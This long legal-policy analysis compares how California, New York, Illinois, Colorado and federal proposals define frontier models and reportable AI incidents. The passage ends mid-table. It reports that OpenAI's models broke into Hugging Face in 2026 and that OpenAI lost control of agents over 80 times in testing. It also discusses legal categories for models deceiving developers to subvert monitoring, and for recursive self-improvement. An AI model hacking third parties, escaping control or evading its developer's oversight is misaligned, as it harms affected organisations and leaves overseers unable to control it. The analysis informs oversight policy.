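The complaint about basic functions is weaker. A general model has no fixed use to judge it by, and its developer has to secure and test it before any customer has it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argues that rules on use come too late for such a model, since nobody can reliably enforce them on its users. Newsom's preferred criteria, such as critical decisions and sensitive data, suit a hiring tool or a credit score, but they have little to do with a model that someone steals or one that acts against its developer's instructions. Newsom had a better point about cost. A developer whose expensive model proved mediocre would still have paid for yearly audits, and after June the bill offered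 no exemption.

The argument resumed in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, and Wiener said that the governor should have signed SB 1047. That bill might well have required a report. Its duties would have begun before training, whether or not a model was later released, and developers would have had 72 hours to report autonomous behaviour that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if no such harm followed. OpenAI could still have disputed that the break-in increased that risk, and the models involved would have had to meet both the compute and the cost thresholds.

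## California's law of 2025: "frontier model"

Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't ban any model or set a safety standard that models must meet. Four definitions, each built on the one before, determine which companies have these duties. A separate definition, of "critical safety incident", determines what they have to report, and problems with it emerged within seven months.

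### From "foundation model" to "large frontier developer"

AGORA's text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) starts with a broad category and narrows it twice, first by compute and then by revenue.

| Category | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | None on its own |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Makes its developer a frontier developer |
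| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or has started to | Must publish a short report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Must also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use |

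The short report gives details such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but little about safety. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The Act's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

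Revenue is an odd way to decide who needs a safety framework. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before it has sold anything. The start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no framework, however capable the model is. If it then earns $800 million in 2027, the heavier duties begin in January 2028. A laboratory owned by a big company gets no such delay, because the law adds together the revenue of all firms under common control.

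The law is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company never releases. A developer must publish the report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to outsiders for something other than development or testing. But a large developer's framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

### How the categories narrowed in 2025

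After the 2024 veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers to advise on a replacement. In their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), they regarded thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and wanted legislators to choose them to suit the purpose of each policy. The group considered compute the most attractive measure of a model's cost but preferred to combine it with other measures, and it was sceptical of general thresholds based on a company's size. It also advised the state to keep a way of changing both what the thresholds measure and their values.

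Wiener's bill was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The July version, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), was considerably broader than the law Newsom signed.

| | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had trained a model above 10^26 operations; the committee added a minimum revenue of $100 million | Those above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue |
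| Models covered | All of the company's foundation models | Only those above 10^26 operations |
| Scale of a "catastrophic risk" | Over 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| Reporting stolen or altered model weights | Always | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| Reporting loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or injury |
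| Who can redefine the main category | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology |

According to the committee's analysis of the September amendments, the bill was narrowed because of "opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, while Anthropic supported it. The amendments also removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

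Some changes broadened the law. The number of victims needed for a risk to count as catastrophic fell from 100 to 50. Under the committee's July version, a company with $60 million in revenue would have had no duties even if its model was the largest in the world, and the final law gives it the lighter set of duties. But a company with $300 million in revenue lost most of the duties the July version had given it.

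The definition of catastrophic risk also came to cover fewer cyberattacks, though this change has received less attention than the revenue figure. In July, the bill's list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal gang directs a model step by step to help shut down a power grid, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

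The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers keeps some of the older wording. Its definition of "critical safety incident" covers any foundation model and includes the theft of model weights if it damages property, so the phrase has two meanings in the Act. An employee who assesses the risk of such incidents can qualify for protection while working on models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, if the company has trained at least one model with more than that.

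The final law covers only the largest models and reserves its main duties for rich companies, a limitation Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and could then require another law.

### Does a company inherit the compute of the model it adapts?

SB 53 is unclear about whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the compute used to train the original. A model's total compute includes compute for "the original training run" and for any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law doesn't specify how to count compute when one company did the original training and another made the changes.

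According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the compute used to train the original model seems to count when another company fine-tunes it. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, a holiday rental company that makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer.

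To see how little training this could involve, take the open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters from the SB 1047 example, which needed 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of customer conversations would take:

6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 operations

This is one 40,000th of the original training. Airbnb's revenue is well above $500 million, so adapting a tool that answers questions about refunds would make it a *large* frontier developer, which would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

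Leaving out the original compute creates the opposite problem. Curl's example is Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. Cursor could fine-tune an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best available and sell the result without becoming a frontier developer. Curl worries that such companies would release very capable models with little oversight.

The definition of "frontier developer" suggests that the Cursor problem is the real one. It requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. In the example, Airbnb used 6 × 10^21 operations and another company used the rest. The fine-tuned model may well be a frontier model, but Airbnb would not be a frontier developer. The state could reply that the clause refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. But that reading would make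 the words about what the person has used almost pointless, and courts usually try to give every phrase some effect.

If this reading is right, two companies can jointly produce a frontier model that has no frontier developer. Suppose one releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other trains it further with the same amount. The total is 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used more than 10^26. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and the EU has its one-third criterion, but SB 53 has nothing similar.

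Even a clear rule would be hard to apply because, as Curl notes, Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen. A rough estimate is possible if a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data. One of the largest open-weight Qwen models of 2025 used 22 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations

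That is about a twentieth of California's threshold, so the Airbnb example was probably hypothetical when Curl wrote. It becomes more realistic as developers release larger open-weight models.

Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but leave out Airbnb. Someone would still have to define "substantial". He also expects the Department of Technology to make the change, but the law only lets the department recommend one to the legislature. (The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments for its first review until June 2026.)

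Curl warns that a developer could avoid SB 53 by releasing only a smaller model distilled from its largest one. The enacted text partly prevents this, because a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whether or not it releases that model. But if the distilled model's compute stayed below that threshold, it is not a frontier model, so the company can release it without the public report, and the law only encourages the company to report incidents that involve it. The July version would have covered the distilled model too.

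### Which definition failed in the Hugging Face incident

According to Pho, California officials concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The models may not have met the law's definition of a frontier model, or the break-in may not have met its definition of a critical safety incident.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and most of them require physical harm.

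| Kind of incident | Did the event fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injuries |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No reported harm near the scale of 50 victims or $1 billion |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
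| A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Deception is the only category that can apply when nobody has been harmed. OpenAI could argue that its models attacked another company's systems and did not deceive OpenAI, or that the behaviour arose in a test designed to provoke it. The state could answer that a test of hacking skill is not a test of whether a model deceives its developer. Even then, the event would have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't explain how to measure that.

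In response, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order asked officials to study several possible changes to the law, including a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". It didn't request a change to the definition of "frontier model". Its wording implies that the companies involved were already large frontier developers, although this doesn't prove that the particular models had passed 10^26 operations.

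OpenAI's request for amendments in August suggests instead that the law missed the event because of the stage the models had reached. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation.

The text of SB 53 gives this second explanation little support. The law's incident report form must include a field for whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model, which would make little sense if unreleased models didn't count. If a model already on sale had broken into Hugging Face without hurting anyone, the incident would still have fallen outside the same three categories, because they require harm. If an unreleased frontier model had broken into a hospital's computers and a patient had died as a result, its developer would have had to report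 it.

Whether a model is covered may depend on how far its training has gone, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past that total, but a model trained with only 6 × 10^25 operations so far may not yet be a frontier model. If the model escaped at that point, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. There is no indication that this happened in July.

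"Critical safety incident" was therefore most likely the definition that failed, mainly because it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. But in December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, said it was "unclear" whether the event met the threshold. That possibility can't be ruled out, probably because the definition also has a category for deception.

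The July 2025 bill would have been more likely to cover the event. It included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which might have applied if Hugging Face had to pay to investigate and repair its systems. Its deception category did not require evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. The restriction was publicly known when Newsom signed the law. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* said the law required reports only in cases of physical harm, which was nearly right.

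### OpenAI's request

Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training, and it wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen their security throughout development.

OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of these incidents, limited to conduct capable of getting past a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. It would drop the injury requirement and presumably cover the Hugging Face break-in. But it would leave out a model that switched off its own monitoring or copied itself across OpenAI's servers, because no third party would be involved. Such events might be the best early warning of a later attack on somebody else. Newsom asked in his order for a considerably wider definition that covers "a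 range of loss-of-control incidents".

Another dispute concerned duties that don't depend on the definition of an incident. A large frontier developer must follow its own framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including ones on loss of control, and the group alleged that it hadn't done so for its latest models. If the allegation is right, the state could seek a fine without showing that anyone was hurt.

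### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident and similar ones. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the case rests on two much more general laws: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and unlawful business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the public.

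Under these two laws, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful or unfair, or that it created a nuisance. It doesn't have to prove that a model took more than 10^26 operations to train or that anyone died. Bonta alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta's complaint names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and that he blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

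The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the Attorney General's investigation. Company officials had reportedly told his office that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company withheld the details. Under a working duty to report, the state would have received at least a short description of each event.

One disadvantage of general laws is that the state must argue after the fact about what a responsible developer would have done, while under a reporting rule the company knows in advance what it must do. The penalties may also be small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each would owe $200,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, and Bonta is also asking for repayment of losses and an order to stop the practices.

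OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It objected that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

### The state's November report

Two days later, Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and expand incident reporting. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

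The report also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown. Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that officials would do this when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Newsom presented the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation, so they do not yet bind developers.

The governor's summary describes the minimum standards as rules that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would end SB 53's approach of singling out the largest models and cover even a two-person company with a scheduling app. Most of the other recommendations concern powerful models, so the phrase may be loose wording in a press release.

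### AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December 2026, legislators introduced two bills that would put many of these ideas into law. One of them, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that AB 1 would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses for its presumption of systemic risk.

By Epoch AI's count in May 2026, the change would have raised the number of known models above the threshold from three to around eighteen. It would probably have made no difference to the Hugging Face case, which was outside the law for other reasons. A separate change, a wider definition of critical safety incident, matters more to that case. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) describes a definition that would include the previous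 summer's losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

AB 1 would also replace the revenue test, defining a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on research and development of frontier AI. The start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales would have the full duties while training its model, instead of a year or more later. Airbnb probably wouldn't have them, even if it inherited Qwen's compute, because fine-tuning a customer-service model costs far less than $100 million. Cursor's status would depend on how much it spent on building its own models. This test is close to the middle path Curl had proposed.

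However, research spending is harder for outsiders to check than revenue. A company could describe part of its spending as product development, or argue that work on a specialised model is not "frontier" research. The lower compute threshold also makes it more important to settle whether a fine-tuned model inherits the compute used to train the original. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold but above AB 1's. If the original compute counts, any company that fine-tunes this model could become a frontier developer with at least the basic duties.

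Under the bill, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Its Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He supports the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes much further. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of computing power that a company can devote to AI research, set a minimum level of spending on safety, and make a company wait before using a new model in its own research. The state could eventually limit how fast or how far capabilities advance. Under SB 27, the meaning of "AI research" could matter as much as the meaning of "frontier model", because companies often use the same chips and engineers for research and for running products. Bonta and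 his department are sponsoring both bills, but as of early December 2026 SB 53 remains the law.

### The case for a narrow law

SB 53's limits have defenders. The legislature's findings say the aim is to follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A high compute threshold serves that aim well, since a company is very unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations unintentionally. Lowering the threshold would bring in firms with fewer lawyers and, usually, less capable models.

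Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises concerns about paperwork even for large developers. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, even if nothing has changed. The foundation warns that unless officials analyse these documents and learn from them, the result could be "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real dangers. The foundation also hopes that a flexible scope will keep state laws consistent until Congress passes a federal one.

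Another argument is that the state should learn before it regulates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an answer to the dilemma that early rules may entrench bad policy while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state evidence about how well those precautions work. The paper still treats the choice of which companies to cover as open, and it calls for California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

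These arguments justify covering few companies better than they justify defining incidents narrowly. A law meant to collect evidence doesn't work well if the state has to learn about a major break-in from the company's own announcement. Too many trivial reports could make the important ones harder to find, but a state office could read reports on the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reportedly acknowledged. California could widen the definition of an incident without changing the 10^26 threshold.

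## New York, Illinois and Congress: versions of California's definition

New York and Illinois have adopted SB 53's definition of "frontier model" almost unchanged, and two proposals in Congress use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. New York first passed a different definition, which would have covered some much smaller models.

### The definition New York gave up

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. A model could qualify as a frontier model in two ways. The first, which was close to the test in SB 1047, required more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The second covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if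 the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

At $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24. Suppose a laboratory has a frontier model and uses its outputs to train a smaller one, with 100 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This training costs about $6.3 million, so the smaller model would also have been a frontier model under New York's first definition. Under California's wording, the model reaches only 9% of the threshold.

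The clause mainly affected the big laboratories' own products, because only a "large developer" had duties. A company became a large developer by spending over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so a start-up that distilled someone else's model for $6.3 million would have had no duties.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The distillation clause was open to that objection because many developers train partly on text generated by other models, and it is hard to say how much such text makes a model "distilled".

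Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The law no longer covers a model that learned from a larger frontier model if training it took no more than 10^26 operations. As under SB 53, a laboratory can release such a model without a public report. Removing the cost floor brought other models under the law. For example, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $84 million cost too little to meet the first definition but meets the new one.

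The amendments also replaced the compute test for companies with a revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this narrowed the group with the heaviest duties. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that had spent $200 million on training would have been a large developer under the original act, but now has only the lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

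### What New York adds

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck finds that the two laws have the same scope except for two qualifiers in New York's.

The first is that New York's law applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in New York. This excludes few commercial products, because a model trained in Texas and sold online to customers in Manhattan is deployed in New York. It could exclude a model that a California laboratory uses only on its own premises, which SB 53 covers. MultiState suggests that this requirement may help the state defend the law in court. The US Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business that takes place entirely elsewhere.

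The second qualifier exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. A company founded by professors would not qualify. Few universities can spend $70 million on one training run, so the exemption probably changes nothing today, but it would matter more if computing became much cheaper.

New York, unlike California, will also have a public register of the developers its law covers. A large frontier developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and the department will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list will show which companies accept the classification and make it easy to see which are missing.

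The department can also write regulations, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. New York's regulators could perhaps use this power to settle whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the compute used to train the original model. They probably could not change the 10^26 figure, since an agency normally can't rewrite a number in a statute.

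### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, so a company that is a large frontier developer under California's law should expect to be one under Illinois's.

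The main difference is in the duties. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The borrowed revenue test therefore has larger consequences than in California. A developer with $510 million in revenue must pay for an audit, but one with $490 million does not have to, even if their models are equally capable.

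SB 315 also reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities and counties can't make their own rules. The bill's duties apply to a few companies that train very large models, but Davis Wright Tremaine describes the ban on local rules as covering AI regulation generally. The ban might therefore block a Chicago ordinance on hiring software, even though the ordinance would have nothing to do with frontier models.

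### Three federal proposals

Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a substitute for federal action. According to Capitol News Illinois, he thought Congress "ought to be passing similar legislation". Some companies also want a federal law based on the state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in June 2026 to write the three state laws into federal law and then bar states from regulating the same matters (preemption).

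The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they introduced a revised version of its rules on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, said it represented the policy framework Anthropic (2026) had released in June. The bill therefore presumably has the same scope as the framework.

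| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework and bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Companies with any duties | Over $50 million in revenue in the previous year | Any company that trains such a model | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
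| Companies with heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years; a top tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion | No separate tier |
| Who may change the figures | The definitions clause fixes them | The Commerce Department, but only upwards | A government agency would review them at least once a year |
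| Effect on state law | Three-year freeze on state laws about model development | Blocks state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Blocks some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting |

SB 53 gives the lighter duties to the start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales. The Great American AI Act draft would give it no duties, because it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would give it the lighter duties even if it spent the whole $3 billion, because a company must meet both a spending test and a revenue test to count as "large". Under Anthropic's framework, meeting either test is enough, so the start-up would have every duty once it spent more than $1 billion in a year.

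Under California's revenue test, a fast-growing company may not enter a higher tier until January. The FRONTIER Act shortens that delay by repeating its calculation on the first day of each month, using the previous 36 months.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department, when changing the bill's thresholds, to choose levels that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the computation threshold, because they let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computation. The requirement therefore conflicts with the bill's rule that the department may raise that threshold but never lower it.

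The bill also brings back distillation, but uses it much more narrowly than New York did. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to later models trained "in substantial part" on the first model's outputs, regardless of how much compute those later models used. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It probably would not cover a foreign competitor that copied the model's abilities on its own.

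### What each proposal would do to state law

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the FRONTIER Act's targets. The Act's text is less clear, because it blocks state laws that impose "new" duties but doesn't explain what counts as new.

The clause also seems to block state rules for models that the bill's federal duties would not cover. The federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, while the clause refers to "an AI model" and to developers of any size. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control, the developer might have no federal duty to report the escape, and the clause could prevent a state from requiring a report. States would have a better argument for their own transparency and audit rules, because there the clause depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the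 bill defines by reference to frontier models. The clause would leave in place general laws, state rules on how people use AI, and rules protecting children.

The June draft would have frozen state laws. Both the freeze and the draft's federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the freeze could apply to all three state frontier laws.

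Anthropic's framework opposed preemption unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. The leaked bill would override some state laws, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*. Whether this is consistent with the framework depends on how strong the bill is. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though the framework's compute threshold is ten times lower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would rewrite part of the bill.

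Congress had enacted none of the three by early December 2026. Only the FRONTIER Act has a bill number, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

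### One test or one repeated mistake

Because the definitions share wording, a developer can add up its training compute and check its revenue once and get the same answer in all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as "essentially a national framework", reached without Congress. States can still experiment with duties, as Illinois has done with audits and New York with its register.

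Common wording saves companies only a little work on thresholds, though, because a company with $500 million in revenue can easily compare one total with three different numbers. It helps more with incidents, because employees have to decide quickly during an emergency whether to report. New York allows 72 hours for most incidents and California allows 15 days, but both use the same definition, according to Gluck's comparison.

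That definition is also the clearest example of a copied mistake. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes injury, which probably kept the Hugging Face break-in outside the law. New York's act and Anthropic's framework have the same requirement, and Illinois follows California's template closely. Obernolte and Trahan had left the injury requirement out of their June draft, before the break-in became public, and the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model.

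New York also copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its gap for cyberattacks that a person directs. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by adding help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of dangers. But it worsens another problem by keeping SB 53's unclear sentence about fine-tuning a "preceding foundation model" while dropping the words "has used, or intends to use", which are Airbnb's best argument that it is not a frontier developer. Airbnb would probably face only the basic duties, since the large tier requires $1 billion in development spending.

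Agreement among three states can also make the 10^26 figure look better supported than it is. The Center for Data Innovation finds "no strong technical basis" for the current definitions and traces the figure to Biden's order. New York and Illinois repeated it without adding evidence. The center still worries that definitions will diverge, and it wants Congress to have a federal testing body develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

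If one state corrects the shared definition, the states' definitions could differ, at least for a time. If California passed AB 1 and lowered its threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model there but not in New York or Illinois. The other two states could follow California, as they did before. The FRONTIER Act might prevent states from correcting the threshold this way. If 10^26 proved too high, the Commerce Department could not lower it, and states that tried to require safety reports for models below it could face a preemption challenge.

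## Colorado and New York City: definitions based on decisions about people

Laws on frontier models cover only models trained with a very large amount of computation. A bank can fit a credit scorecard with fewer than a billion operations, and the scorecard can still lead the bank to deny someone a mortgage. Some laws therefore cover software that affects decisions about people, whatever the size of the model. They usually call such software "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT.

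Most employers and lenders keep a human involved in their decisions, so these laws have to specify how much the software's output must influence a decision for them to apply. Colorado, New York City and California have set different thresholds, and all three have revised their wording.

### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent discrimination by AI. Its scope depended on a chain of four terms:

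1. An "artificial intelligence system" infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. This is close to the OECD's wording.
2. The system is "high-risk" if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one.
3. A "consequential decision" significantly affects whether a consumer gets something, or on what terms, in one of eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.
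4. A "substantial factor" is an AI output that assists in making the decision and "is capable of altering the outcome".

The fourth term made the act broad. Suppose a landlord reads a tenant's risk score, phones two former landlords and rejects the application. The score helped with the decision and could have changed it, so the scoring system is high-risk under the act, even if the phone calls alone would have led to the same result.

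The act excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, much as the EU does. It also excluded 18 technologies, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets and video games, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. That was already the test for being high-risk, so the list excluded almost nothing, though it may have reassured businesses. A calculator that had no effect on anyone's loan, for example, would not have been high-risk even without the list.

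Companies that used high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system every year. These duties never applied. Legislators postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026, and xAI challenged the act in federal court. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law to replace it.

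### What moved in and out of scope in 2026

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The new act no longer depends on a definition of AI. It defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to produce an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The act's duties apply when someone uses ADMT to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which makes it "covered ADMT".

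| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
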